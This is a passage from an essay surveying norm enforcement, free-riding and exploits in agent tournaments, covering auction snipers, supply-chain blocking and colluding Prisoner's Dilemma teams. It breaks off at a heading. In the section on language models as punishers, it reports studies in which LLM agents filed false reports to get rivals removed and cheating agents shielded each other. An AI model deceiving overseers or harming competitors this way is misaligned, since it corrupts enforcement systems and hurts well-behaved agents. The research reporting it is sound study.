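In Axelrod's game, any player might see any other player defect. *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks* (Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi, 2011) placed 50 players on networks in which only neighbours could see and punish each other, although a defection still hurt everyone. To punish a neighbour for ignoring a defection, a player also had to be linked to the defector.

Their mathematical analysis suggests that the norm can be stable only if the network has enough of these three-way connections. Adding more of them helps, but extra links that don't form such connections do harm. Each extra link gives a player more defections to punish, and the player loses 2 points each time. If the two neighbours have no acquaintances in common, nobody will notice when one lets the other off. A metanorm should therefore work better in a village than among strangers who each deal with many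 separate partners.

### Language models as punishers

Language models often pay to punish even when they have no stake. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) had several models judge how one player had divided money with another. A model could give up part of its own ten dollars to wipe out the first player's earnings. Several models did so about as often as people do, and DeepSeek-V3 did so most often. But the experiment did not replace models that punished with models that kept more of their money, so nothing in it selected against vengefulness.

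Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, added selection pressure by letting agents copy more successful ones. Eight agents shared restaurant bills and could defect by ordering the expensive meal. Some were instructed to punish both defectors and non-punishers. When the language model chose the size of the penalties, the strategy of defecting until punished took over. When the experimenters set the target's loss at three or six times the punisher's, the punishing strategies won. The evidence is preliminary because there were only six runs of ten meals each. The agents were also told to enforce the metanorm, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen to.

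*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a similar power among self-interested traders, who did badly with it. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered goods, and each could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Honest traders earned 685 points over 200 rounds, the worst result among the eight sets of rules, compared with 1,209 in a market where agents could only talk. Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame, can't be the whole explanation, because if everyone had merely declined to punish, the market should have done about as well as the one without sanctions. The market with sanctions was already well behind in the first 50 rounds, before the experimenters added any dedicated cheats. The agents may have punished the wrong targets, or the difference may be partly luck, since each set of rules had only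 one run.

Punishment was also misdirected in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), where small models played a game in which everyone can contribute to a shared pot and then pay to punish others. The models punished the most generous contributors most. The option to punish lowered contributions slightly, whereas it raised them substantially in the original experiment with people. Part of the effect could come from the software that turned the models' written answers into numbers.

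Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, gave seven GPT-4 agents a version of Axelrod's game with all the payoffs multiplied by ten and a discussion after each exam. They report that a metanorm emerged, but their examples are the reverse of Axelrod's. Cheats protected each other, and when almost everyone had cheated, the group punished agents who punished cheating. Punishment can support a bad norm as easily as a good one, as Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

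Agents can also use enforcement against competitors, like the two defectors in Galan and Izquierdo's exception. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules and removed anyone reported. Models trained on bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against rivals, although their training data didn't mention reporting. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbots, well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as the others. In a shared fishery, where overfishing hurt the reporter too, the same models' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt reduced the abuse by tracking each agent's reliability and penalising repeated false reports more heavily.

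## Last-moment bidding in auction tournaments, 1990 to 2001

In the norms game, players gained by leaving the punishing to others. Markets have a similar problem. A trader who makes public offers helps everyone else work out what the goods will sell for, but gives away information and risks committing itself too early, so it may do better to let others bargain first. Entrants in two auction contests, one at the Santa Fe Institute and one about booking holidays, found that waiting could work very well.

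### How a double auction works

In a double auction, the format stock exchanges use, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and either side can accept the other's offer. In experiments, the organiser usually gives each buyer a private value for the goods and each seller a private cost. A buyer's profit is its value minus the price, and a seller's profit is the price minus its cost.

Suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers can each supply one, at costs of 3, 6 and 9. At a price of 7, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium, because supply matches demand. The two trades produce a total profit of 9, the most these traders can make. If the buyer who values the item at 10 instead trades with the seller whose cost is 9, the 8 with the 6, and the 5 with the 3, there are three trades but the total profit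 is only 5.

A market's efficiency is its total profit as a share of the maximum possible, so the first outcome is 100 percent efficient and the second 56 percent. Efficiency doesn't depend on how traders divide the profit. If both trades in the first outcome happen at a price of 6, the buyers get 6 of the 9 points, but at a price of 8 they get only 2. A trader can therefore gain at other traders' expense without making the market less efficient.

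### The Santa Fe tournament

The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, ran its tournament in 1990 and 1991. Axelrod's contests partly inspired it, and he commented on the design. In its guide for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), the institute promised $10,000 in prizes, shared in proportion to trading profits. An entrant therefore needed only to make as much money as possible, not to beat the others.

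Each buyer or seller could trade up to four tokens in a period. Trading alternated between two steps. In the first, anyone with tokens left to trade could improve on the highest bid or the lowest asking price. In the second, the holder of the highest bid or the holder of the lowest asking price could accept the other's price. A trade cancelled both prices, and bargaining started again.

*The Double Auction Market and Inequality* (Brewer and Ratan, 2017) reports that economists wrote 15 of the 30 programs, computer scientists nine and mathematicians three. The other three came from an investment broker, a marketing professor and a pair of cognitive scientists.

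The organisers, Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992), reported that prices typically converged to the competitive equilibrium and that traders realised nearly all the possible gains, although no trader knew the others' values or costs. A simple rule of thumb earned more than programs that predicted prices statistically, calculated optimal offers or learned from experience.

### Kaplan's program

The winning rule came from Todd Kaplan, an economist at the University of Minnesota. Brewer and Ratan call programs of this kind snipers. In their version, a buyer follows these steps:

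1. Wait while the lowest asking price is higher than the token's value, because buying would lose money.
2. Once the asking price is low enough, buy if it is within 10 points of the highest bid, or if it is no higher than the lowest price anyone paid in the previous period.
3. If neither has happened by the time the period is nearly over, accept any asking price that leaves a profit.

To buy, the program bids the full asking price. The selling version is the mirror image.

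The guide had mentioned waiting behind the leading bidders and bidding just before a trade, but warned that this required good knowledge of how the others were likely to behave. Kaplan's program needed only the two best current prices, the range of prices from the previous period and the time remaining.

An example in the guide shows both the benefit and the risk of waiting. Over three steps, the highest bid rises from 80 to 125 to 180, while the lowest asking price falls from 250 to 225 to 200. A buyer who values the token at 230 could buy at 225 in the second step, but would save 25 points by waiting for the third. But another buyer then accepts 200 while the gap is still 20 points, so a sniper waiting for a gap of 10 would miss the deal.

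The program needs other traders to close that gap. Each time they improve an offer, they reveal a little more about what they will accept, and the program uses this information without revealing anything itself. Niu and colleagues report that an analysis of the tournament attributed Kaplan's success to this waiting. The market could still be almost fully efficient because enough other programs made offers. High efficiency is therefore poor evidence that a market's most successful traders help it work.

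### What happens when snipers fill the market

If every trader is a sniper of this kind, nobody makes the first offer and nothing is sold. Brewer and Ratan simulated a market with 20 buyers and 20 sellers to see how it approaches that point. The traders who weren't snipers made random offers that would never lose them money. Each efficiency figure below is an average over 10,000 trading periods.

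| Snipers among the 40 traders | Share of traders | Market efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99% |
| 4 | 10% | 98% |
| 8 | 20% | 96% |
| 12 | 30% | 91% |
| 20 | 50% | 76% |
| 28 | 70% | 45% |
| 36 | 90% | 15% |
| 38 | 95% | 7% |

A few snipers did almost no harm to the market. But with 38 snipers, the only other traders were one random buyer and one random seller, each with three units to trade. Since snipers never trade with each other, at most six deals were possible, compared with about 40 in an efficient market. Average prices stayed close to the equilibrium throughout, so someone who looked only at them would have missed the collapse in trading.

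These results don't apply directly to the program that won at Santa Fe. *Profitability, efficiency, and inequality in double auction markets with snipers* (Brewer and Ratan, 2019) describes its sniper as an entirely parasitic version of that program.

Sniping also became less profitable as it spread. Once snipers made up about 20 percent of the traders, they earned less than the random traders. Many found no bargain and had to accept poor prices at the end of the period, which benefited the traders who had made those offers. If traders could have changed strategy, some snipers would have had a reason to stop while the market was still about 96 percent efficient.

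In *How to Choose the Bidding Strategy in Continuous Double Auctions*, Posada and López-Paredes (2008) mixed snipers with two kinds of trader that adjusted their offers in response to the market. The snipers earned the most in every mixture. Prices converged as long as snipers made up less than half of the traders. Beyond that, the market collapsed unless the snipers were evenly divided between buyers and sellers.

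The difference probably comes from the opponents. Unlike random traders, one of the adaptive strategies cuts its profit margin when nobody accepts its offer, so a sniper gains by waiting.

Posada and López-Paredes also let traders change strategy. When traders with below-average profits tended to copy whichever strategy had earned the most, snipers took over and prices no longer converged. Prices did converge, and sniping did not take over, when traders instead used their own past deals to judge which strategy would have earned them the most. This is a reason to be careful with tournament results, since publishing a winning strategy encourages people to copy it.

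### Booking holidays in 28 auctions

The Trading Agent Competition, first held in July 2000, set a harder problem. Eight programs acted as travel agents, each with eight clients who wanted to visit the same city during a five-day period (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues, 2002, *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition*). The programs bought flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets in 28 simultaneous auctions. A game lasted 15 minutes in 2000 and 12 minutes in 2001.

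A complete trip was worth 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day the client's arrival or departure differed from the preferred date, plus bonuses for entertainment and the better hotel. An incomplete trip was worth nothing. The agent's score was the total value of its clients' trips minus what it spent.

Sixty-four clients competed for 32 rooms a night in two hotels. Each hotel had a separate auction for each of the four nights. The sixteen highest bids in each auction won rooms, and all the winners paid the sixteenth-highest bid. Agents could not withdraw bids or resell rooms.

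Under these rules, a room that an agent still needed could become extremely expensive. Suppose an agent has bought a client's flights and needs one more night in a hotel, with no alternative available. The trip is worthless without the room, so the agent can justify bidding about 1,000 points. It pays much less than its bid if few others do the same, but if sixteen bids reach 1,000, every winner pays at least that much. Several agents bid this way in 2000, and prices rose wildly.

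### The hotel closing rule

In 2000 the hotel auctions normally all closed together at the end of the game. An agent that bid early committed itself to a room before it knew what the rest of the trip would cost, and showed its rivals what it wanted. Agents had no reason to buy flights early either, since fares were as likely to fall as to rise, and most entrants bought them near the end too.

The organisers had expected agents to delay their bids, as they had at Santa Fe, so they added a rule that closed a hotel auction early if nobody bid for a random length of time. Agents got round it by raising their bids by the smallest permitted amount at regular intervals, which kept the auctions open without revealing what anyone was willing to pay. Most agents still placed their serious bids at or near the end, when prices rose sharply and it was too late to plan a different trip.

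For the October 2001 contest, the organisers closed one randomly chosen hotel auction after four minutes, another after five, and so on until the last one closed after eleven. Nobody knew which auction would close next, so token bids were no longer safe and agents had to keep serious bids in every open auction.

The auctions announced prices once a minute, so most agents still waited, calculating during the minute and placing their bids just before it ended, with some margin for network delays. The new rule had replaced one last-minute rush with eight smaller ones, and after each closure agents learned a final price while they could still change their other bids.

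The closing rule therefore determined when agents revealed what they were willing to pay and whether others could use that information. It also made predicting the final price of rooms central to the 2001 contest, whereas in 2000 agents had learned little about those prices during the game. Some entrants used the current price as their prediction, while others fitted curves to the prices so far or trained models on earlier games.

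The organisers also made it expensive to put off buying flights. Fares now tended to rise, and rose faster as the game went on. The published formula implies an average increase of about $200 over the game, with only about $50 of that in the first half. An agent could therefore wait a few minutes for news about hotels at little cost, but not until the end. Some entrants bought all their flights within about a minute, while another took more than four minutes on average.

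To measure progress between the two contests, the organisers entered a copy of ATTac-2000, the top scorer in the 2000 final, in a preliminary round in 2001. They changed one line of its code so that it placed all its bids before the first hotel closed. It averaged 2,412 points and came 13th out of 19, while the leader averaged 3,164. Better opponents probably explain some of the gap, but the agent was also barely adapted to the new rules, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

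Wellman and colleagues acknowledge that real markets rarely close auctions in a random order. A seller who did so might lose customers, since a family planning a holiday would not want to keep bids open on eight rooms.

### The agent that stopped watching

The winner in 2001, livingagents, planned its clients' trips using the opening flight fares and the average hotel prices from earlier games. It bought the flights immediately and bid high enough on hotel rooms to be fairly sure of getting them. It did not monitor hotel prices or revise its plans.

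If all eight agents had done this, they would have pushed hotel prices so high that most trips lost money. But most of Livingagents' opponents watched the auctions and avoided rooms that were becoming expensive, which kept prices lower and steadier for everyone. Livingagents benefited without watching the auctions itself, and avoided the cost of waiting for information or buying spare rooms as insurance. Like Kaplan's program, it relied on others to keep prices reasonable, although it acted at the start of the game instead of the end.

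Livingagents won narrowly, averaging 3,670 points over 24 games against 3,622 for ATTac, a new agent that used machine learning to predict hotel prices and kept revising its bids. Wellman and colleagues estimated how much each agent had gained or lost from the random choice of clients, and after that adjustment ATTac led by 3,664 to 3,604. The final is weak evidence that ignoring prices was better than watching them, but it does show that an agent could do about as well without watching prices when most of the others watched them.

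## A design flaw and its repair in the supply-chain tournaments of 2003 and 2004

Kaplan's program and most of the travel agents gained by acting late. In 2003 the Trading Agent Competition, which also ran the travel game, added a supply-chain game in which agents gained most by acting on the opening day. Many entrants discovered this flaw within weeks. One found a way to block the others, and the organisers' first attempt to repair the flaw failed.

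Much of the evidence comes from a University of Michigan team that competed in both years and studied the results. The team therefore had a reason to present its strategy favorably, but it also ran controlled experiments that others could repeat.

### Six computer makers

Six agents each run a firm that assembles personal computers. The game covers 220 simulated days of 15 seconds each, so it lasts 55 minutes. Every computer needs a processor, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk. The agents buy these parts from eight suppliers and sell 16 models of computer to customers. The organisers' software simulates the suppliers and customers, which follow fixed policies. The agent with the most money at the end wins, and unsold stock is worth nothing.

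To buy parts, an agent sends a supplier a request that specifies a quantity and a delivery date. It can send each supplier up to ten requests a day, in order of priority. The supplier picks an agent at random, considers its top remaining request, makes an offer and reserves the capacity to fulfil it. It repeats this until it has dealt with every request. If it can't deliver everything on time, it can offer a smaller quantity on the requested date, the full quantity later, or both. The agent accepts or rejects the offers the next day.

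Customers send an average of between 80 and 320 requests a day. *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM*, by Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues (2004), puts the average request at 10.5 computers, so customers want between 840 and 3,360 computers a day. The suppliers can normally make enough processors for about 2,000. Demand often stays high or low for most of a game, and an agent doesn't know on day 0 which it will get.

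### Why parts were cheapest on day 0

Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*, give the formula that suppliers used to set prices in 2003:

price = *b* − 0.5 × *b* × (free capacity ÷ total capacity)

Here *b* is the part's base price. Total capacity is the number of units the supplier would normally make before the delivery date, at 500 a day. Free capacity is the number it expects to have left after meeting its existing commitments.

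Suppose an agent wants a part delivered in 20 days. The part has a base price of $100, and the supplier can make 10,000 units by then. If it has promised none of them, the price is $50. If it has promised half, the price is $75, and if it has promised nearly all of them, the price is close to $100.

It makes sense for busy suppliers to charge more. But on day 0 no supplier has any orders, so parts cost half their base price, the lowest price possible. An agent could order parts that day at this price for any delivery date, even months later.

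Each customer had a price limit between 75 and 125 percent of the combined base price of a computer's parts. A computer made from half-price parts could therefore earn a profit even from the customer with the lowest limit, unless competition pushed prices down.

### The rush

Twenty agents took part in 2003. Estelle and colleagues identify TacTex, from the University of Texas, as the first to order heavily on day 0. In its first qualifying game it requested 8,000 units of every part from every supplier, and it finished the qualifying round with the highest average profit, $33.65 million. Others followed, and by the second seeding round, in mid-July, all nine agents that placed above Michigan's entry, Deep Maize, were buying aggressively on day 0. Nobody discussed the strategy on the competition's message boards, perhaps because the teams realised how valuable it was.

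Buying early saved money, and it became more attractive as other agents did it. Their orders used up the suppliers' capacity, which raised prices and reduced availability for anyone who waited.

Agents ordered enough parts for most of the year before they knew what customers would want. If demand was low, they had far more parts than they could use. They had already committed to paying for them, and any left at the end would be worthless, so it was better to sell a computer at a loss than not to sell it at all. Agents undercut each other until they all lost money. Huge orders also led to uneven deliveries, and an agent with thousands of processors but no memory couldn't build anything.

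Ketter and colleagues, who entered an agent from the University of Minnesota, compared 20 high-demand games with 20 low-demand games. The correlation between an agent's day-0 orders and its final bank balance was 0.54 in the high-demand games and −0.32 in the low-demand games. The order in which suppliers considered requests also affected the results. Ketter and colleagues conclude that the suppliers' first replies were enough to predict the winner of a high-demand game. That seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.54 explains less than a third of the variation in final balances, but luck on a single day clearly had too much influence on a 220-day game.

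### An order for 85,000 parts

The Michigan team had expected the rush and at first stayed out of it to avoid encouraging it. Deep Maize's strengths were forecasting demand and adjusting its purchases throughout the game, which would be of little use if everyone bought a year's supply on the first day.

The team's answer was to make it difficult for anyone else to buy on day 0:

1. Deep Maize asks each supplier for 85,000 units of each part by day 30, which is 170 days' worth of production.
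2. The supplier can't do this, so it offers up to 14,000 units on day 30 or the full order by about day 172. It reserves capacity for the full order until Deep Maize replies.
3. Agents whose requests the supplier considers later that day can get almost nothing for delivery before day 172.
4. The next day, Deep Maize accepts the smaller quantity at a low price and rejects the full order.

The supplier's capacity is then free again, except for the 14,000 units. If it has no other orders, the formula sets the price at about 78 percent of the base price for parts wanted in 50 days and 57 percent for parts wanted in 200 days. Agents could therefore still get bargains on day 1, at least for distant delivery dates, but they had to be ready to ask again.

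The organisers had foreseen that agents might place orders they didn't intend to complete, so suppliers gave lower priority in future to agents that rejected their offers. The Michigan team decided to accept the lower priority because most of its rivals were concentrating on day 0, and priority on later days might not matter much. The flaw in the pricing rule had therefore weakened the penalty.

Deep Maize first used the strategy in the second semifinal round, on 12 August 2003. The team had never tested it against other entrants. Partway through a game, someone asked in the competition's chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?"

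### What happened to profits

| Round | Deep Maize | Games | Opening orders per supplier for each part | Average profit per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal 1, heat 1 | Absent | 9 | 59,390 | $2.97M |
| Semifinal 1, heat 2 | Present, not blocking | 9 | 46,989 | −$3.05M |
| Semifinal 2, heat 1 | Blocking | 8 | 27,377 | $7.02M |
| Semifinal 2, heat 2 | Absent | 9 | 70,744 | −$17.51M |
| Final | Blocking | 16 | 27,172 | $4.05M |

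A supplier normally produces 110,000 units of a part during a game. In the second semifinal heat without Deep Maize, the agents ordered nearly two thirds of that amount at the start and lost an average of $17.51 million each. In the heat with blocking, the agents ordered a quarter of that amount at the start and made an average of $7.02 million each.

The $24.5 million difference is almost certainly larger than the effect of blocking. There were only 17 games, and the two heats had different agents. RedAgent, which won the tournament, and PackaTAC both played in the blocked heat. They bought parts throughout the game, so they depended less on day 0 than many other entrants did. Network problems also prevented Deep Maize from blocking in one of the eight games, and Estelle and colleagues excluded a ninth in which a rival lost its connection.

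Across all the semifinal and final games, the average profit was $3.97 million with blocking, compared with a loss of $4.02 million without it. This difference was reported as only marginally significant. It was partly luck, because demand varied between games. Adjusted for demand, the averages were a profit of $5.20 million with blocking and a loss of $1.41 million without it, a gap of $6.6 million. Blocking helped when demand was low but reduced profits when demand was very high, because large early orders pay off in a boom.

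Deep Maize came second in the final with an average of $9.47 million, behind RedAgent's $11.61 million. Both had fallback plans for buying more parts immediately after day 0. WhiteBear, the only finalist that bought nothing after day 0, came last. Kiekintveld and colleagues report that WhiteBear got about 54,000 parts a game, compared with RedAgent's 254,000.

### The rush as an empirical game

Estelle and colleagues built an empirical game to separate the effect of blocking from everything else that differed between the heats. They used two versions of Deep Maize that differed only in how they bought parts on day 0. The aggressive version ordered large quantities from every supplier, while the baseline version treated day 0 like any other day. They ran at least 30 games for each combination of the two, with and without a blocker.

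Without a blocker, each additional aggressive agent reduced the six agents' combined profit by an average of $20.9 million. Yet in the only equilibrium where all six follow the same strategy, each buys aggressively with probability 0.82 and expects to lose $9.59 million. If the $20.9 million average holds for any number of aggressive agents, six baseline agents would each have made roughly $7.5 million.

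This resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that once four agents are buying aggressively, the other two do better by holding back. There is also an equilibrium with four aggressive agents and two baseline agents.

With a blocker present, the game has two equilibria in which the other agents all follow the same strategy. In one, they buy aggressively with probability 0.03 and expect to make $5.92 million. In the other, they do so with probability 0.99 and expect to make $7.01 million. The equilibria can differ this much because how aggressively an agent buys hardly matters when a blocker is present. An agent could gain less than $1 million by changing how aggressively it bought, compared with as much as $10.6 million without a blocker.

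When Estelle and colleagues let each agent choose whether to block, they found an equilibrium in which each agent blocks with probability 0.58. At that rate, more than 99 percent of games would have at least one blocker. Rational agents might therefore have found this remedy without help from the organisers. However, every agent in the experiment was a version of Deep Maize, and other programs might have responded differently.

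### The 2004 rules

The organisers tried to discourage early buying by changing the suppliers' pricing policy, dividing the customers into market segments and introducing a charge for storage. Agents still bought heavily on day 0 in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold for the rest of the event.

Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that this didn't work either. In games without blocking, agents ordered 14 percent more parts on day 0 than in 2003.

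One likely reason is that the charge applied only to parts in the warehouse, and agents could order parts on day 0 for delivery when they needed them. In the 2004 final, the five agents that bought processors on day 0 each paid an average of 56 to 61 percent of the base price for processors over the whole game. The one agent that bought none on day 0 paid 74 percent. If the storage charge was 100 percent of a part's base price per year, a saving of 14 percentage points would cover about a month of storage, so an agent that spread out its deliveries could easily save more than it paid for storage.

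### Testing the storage charge

To test whether the organisers had simply set the storage charge too low, Kiekintveld and colleagues treated the contest as a two-stage game. The designer first chooses the charge. The agents see it and then all decide at once how much to buy on day 0.

A designer who thinks this way can't judge a new charge by assuming that agents will behave as they did before. Each charge creates a different game, so the designer has to work out what the agents would do in that game. There may be several equilibria, and Kiekintveld and colleagues judged each charge by the worst of them. If *s*₁ to *s*₆ are the six agents' day-0 purchases, a charge succeeds only if

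*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₆ ≤ *α*

in every equilibrium, where *α* is the most day-0 buying that the designer will tolerate.

They again used versions of Deep Maize. The tournament version requested 11,800 units of each part from each supplier on day 0. In the experiment, an agent could multiply this quantity by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. If the six agents' multipliers added up to 3, the agents would together order about a third of everything the suppliers could make during the game.

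Six agents and six multipliers give 462 combinations for each charge. Kiekintveld and colleagues tested annual charges of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 percent. They ran 2,670 games over six months, which covered only about a tenth of the combinations.

They therefore looked for approximate equilibria in two ways. First, they estimated the missing payoffs from those they had measured and looked for equilibria in the resulting game. Second, they searched from a promising combination, testing what happened when one agent switched to a different multiplier. They counted a combination as stable if they found no switch that gained an agent more than $2.5 million.

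Both methods showed that higher charges reduced early buying. But at the 2004 tournament's average charge of 100 percent, they predicted that the multipliers would still add up to between about 3 and 4.5, meaning that agents would order between a third and a half of the suppliers' total output on the first day. The tournament agents bought slightly more than the highest prediction. The rush therefore seems to have been largely a rational response to the new rules.

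Kiekintveld and colleagues then looked for a charge that would bring the total below 2, though even a total of 2 meant more early buying than they wanted. They extended the trend in their results and estimated that 320 percent would be enough. But when they simulated that charge, the total was still between 2.7 and 3.3, only slightly lower than at 200 percent, and the agents lost money in almost every game. Even if a still higher charge had eventually stopped the rush, it would have ruined the computer makers it was meant to help.

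Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman conclude in *Empirical Mechanism Design* (2006) that no reasonable charge was likely to have worked. Wellman and colleagues call this the first study explicitly framed as empirical mechanism design, which means choosing rules by simulating how agents would respond to each version. Testing other strategies might have changed the result, but would not necessarily have shown the charge to be more effective. The tournament agents bought even more than the model predicted.

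The method was also too slow to fix the 2004 contest once it had begun. The simulations took six months, and the organisers raised the charge between rounds. To use the method, they would have had to run the simulations before announcing the rules.

### FreeAgent's version of blocking

The 2004 rules did make Deep Maize's original trick unprofitable. The trick relied on accepting a smaller quantity at a low price, but suppliers now charged very high prices for such partial orders. A blocker had to pay those prices or buy its parts later, with a damaged reputation.

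FreeAgent limited the damage. In the final, it blocked orders for motherboards, memory and hard disks but bought processors on day 0, like most other agents. Processors account for about half the cost of a computer's parts, so FreeAgent got its most expensive components cheaply. It then bought the rest during the game.

| Agent | Average score | Processors ordered on day 0 | Price paid for processors | Price paid for other parts | Selling price of computers |
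|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeAgent | $10.28M | 61% | 60% | 88% | 90% |
| Mr.UMBC | $8.65M | 57% | 61% | 71% | 83% |
| UMTac-04 | $6.52M | 85% | 56% | 61% | 74% |
| Botticelli | $0.44M | 0% | 74% | 70% | 81% |
| Deep Maize | −$5.12M | 90% | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| SouthamptonSCM | −$10.41M | 81% | 58% | 71% | 85% |

Prices are averages over 14 games, as a percentage of the base price.

Blocking hurt some agents far more than others. UMTac-04 and Mr.UMBC placed large new orders on day 1, when suppliers still had plenty of capacity, and got most of their parts at reasonable prices. SouthamptonSCM also ordered again, but in the wrong proportions, and ended the average game with more than 57,000 unsold parts.

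Deep Maize, which had done the blocking in 2003, was now among the agents harmed. It had plenty of processors but refused to pay high prices for the other parts it needed, so it ended the average game with 12,000 unused processors.

FreeAgent won, but blocking may not have been the main reason. It paid much more than its rivals for the parts it had blocked. Kiekintveld and colleagues think its greatest strength was selling large numbers of computers at high prices, which it did by choosing profitable markets. Blocking may have helped by reducing the competition in those markets, but we can't tell from the final how much it helped, because FreeAgent played in every game.

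### Enforcement or self-interest?

Deep Maize's blocking curbed behaviour that the organisers disliked and had failed to prevent. In that sense it was emergent enforcement, but it was very different from punishment in Axelrod's norms game. It made early buying difficult instead of penalising agents for it, and it affected every agent, including those that wanted only a modest order.

Deep Maize did not follow the norm it was imposing. In the 2003 final it bought 31 percent of its parts on day 0, at the low prices it was keeping from others. Its method was itself an exploit, since it depended on requests that the organisers had tried to deter. The Michigan team said openly that it wanted a game that suited its agent. Self-interest is enough to explain what the team did, and the higher profits for everyone else were a useful side effect.

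Self-interest also made this kind of enforcement easier to sustain than punishment in the norms game, where agents lost points by punishing. A blocker in 2003 got up to 14,000 cheap units of each part from each supplier, so it had a reason to block even if it didn't care about the other agents.

A self-interested enforcer helps others only when doing so suits its own plans. FreeAgent was taking part in the rush for processors, so it did not try to stop it. Its blocking left some rivals unable to complete their computers, and without a comparison to finals with no blocking, it is unclear whether the agents as a whole gained or lost.

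Any judgement also depends on whose interests count. The rush was bad for the computer makers partly because it made computers cheap. Blocking raised their profits by limiting supply in slow markets, as a cartel might, and customers probably paid more as a result. The organisers' software simulated the customers, and the tournament did not score how well they did.

### The redesign after 2004

The organisers revised the game again after the second tournament, as Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010) describe in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents*. Suppliers now hold back roughly half of their future capacity for later business, so agents can't buy up most of the year's output on the first day. An agent that turns down too many offers also pays higher prices and has more trouble getting parts.

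These changes dealt with the problem more directly than a storage charge. They limited how much agents could order early and added a monetary cost to the reputation penalty. That cost still matters when an agent does most of its buying at once.

Collins and colleagues say that experience with agents from 75 teams suggests the organisers have eliminated the kinds of manipulation that could defeat the purpose of the game. This is good evidence, since so many teams had a reason to look for loopholes, but it can't rule out a loophole that nobody has found. Agents still manipulated prices on a smaller scale. They could see only the highest and lowest prices of recent computer sales, so an agent could mislead its rivals about the market by selling a few machines very cheaply. Collins and colleagues regard this as a normal part of the competition.

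## Team entries and programs that read each other's code, from 2004

In 2004 and 2005 Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao reran Axelrod's tournament to mark the twentieth anniversary of his book about it. They invited researchers to submit more than one program, but ranked each program separately. An entrant could therefore win with one program while letting most of the others lose.

A group at the University of Southampton did this in a 2004 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contest. The university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, presented the result as a way for agents to "collude, rather than compete." Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, count 223 programs in the contest, 112 of them from Southampton. The top places in the league without noise were as follows:

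| Place | Program | Submitted by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim | Standard program | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Slany and Kienreich | 100,604 |
| 6 | Adept, leader of a smaller team | Slany and Kienreich | 96,291 |

Grim cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects in every later round. It probably did well because half the field defected against every outsider, and Grim quickly stopped cooperating with those programs.

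### How to lose on purpose

The Southampton group explained its method in a later paper. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe four teams of 28, each with one leader and 27 helpers. Every member opened with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did, and compared the opponent's opening with the team's code. What it did next depended on whom it had met:

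- Two helpers cooperated with each other for the rest of the match.
- A helper that met its leader kept cooperating while the leader kept defecting.
- A helper that met an outsider always defected.
- A leader that met an outsider cooperated twice and then played Tit for Tat.

Suppose a tournament has a leader, one helper and ten rivals that play Tit for Tat. Matches last 200 rounds, every program also plays a copy of itself, and the opening sequence is short enough to ignore.

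| Program | Total if the helper plays Tit for Tat | Total if the helper serves the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 7,200 | 7,600 |
| Each rival | 7,200 | 6,799 |
| Helper | 7,200 | 2,640 |

The helper gives up 4,560 points and the leader gains only 400, but each rival loses 401. The leader therefore goes from a tie to an 801-point lead, about half of which comes from the damage to rivals.

Each further helper adds about 800 points to the lead, because the leader earns 5 points a round from it and a rival earns 1. StarSN beat Grim by 16,446 points, roughly what 21 helpers would provide in this example. With enough helpers, the leader doesn't have to play well to win, and Slany and Kienreich give a formula for how many it needs. If the best independent program averages 3 points a round against the rest of the field and the leader averages 2.5, the leader still wins once helpers make up more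 than a ninth of all programs.

### Recognition when moves go wrong

The 2004 contest also had a league with noise. In their experiments, Rogers and colleagues assumed that one move in ten went wrong, which makes it hard for teammates to recognise each other. If the opening sequence is seven moves long, the chance that all 14 moves by the two players are correct is only 23 percent. A three-move sequence succeeds 53 percent of the time, but it is so short that a quarter of random openings would match either the leader's code or the helpers'.

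To deal with this problem, the Southampton group borrowed error-correcting codes from engineers who send data over unreliable lines. Such a code turns a short message into a longer one, so that the receiver can work out the original even if part of the longer message arrives wrong. The group's 2004 code encoded four binary digits in seven moves and could correct one mistake, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 72 percent. The 2005 code encoded five digits in 15 moves and could correct three mistakes, which raised the chance to 89 percent.

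Southampton won the noisy league in both years. Noise even helped the team, because its members went on cooperating with each other after an accidental defection, while programs that retaliate could get stuck in cycles of retaliation. Rogers and colleagues tested a leader and four helpers against 18 rivals, with 10 percent noise. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round. The helpers, which sacrificed points for the leader, averaged about 2.29, still more than the best rival's 2.22.

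### What the organisers changed

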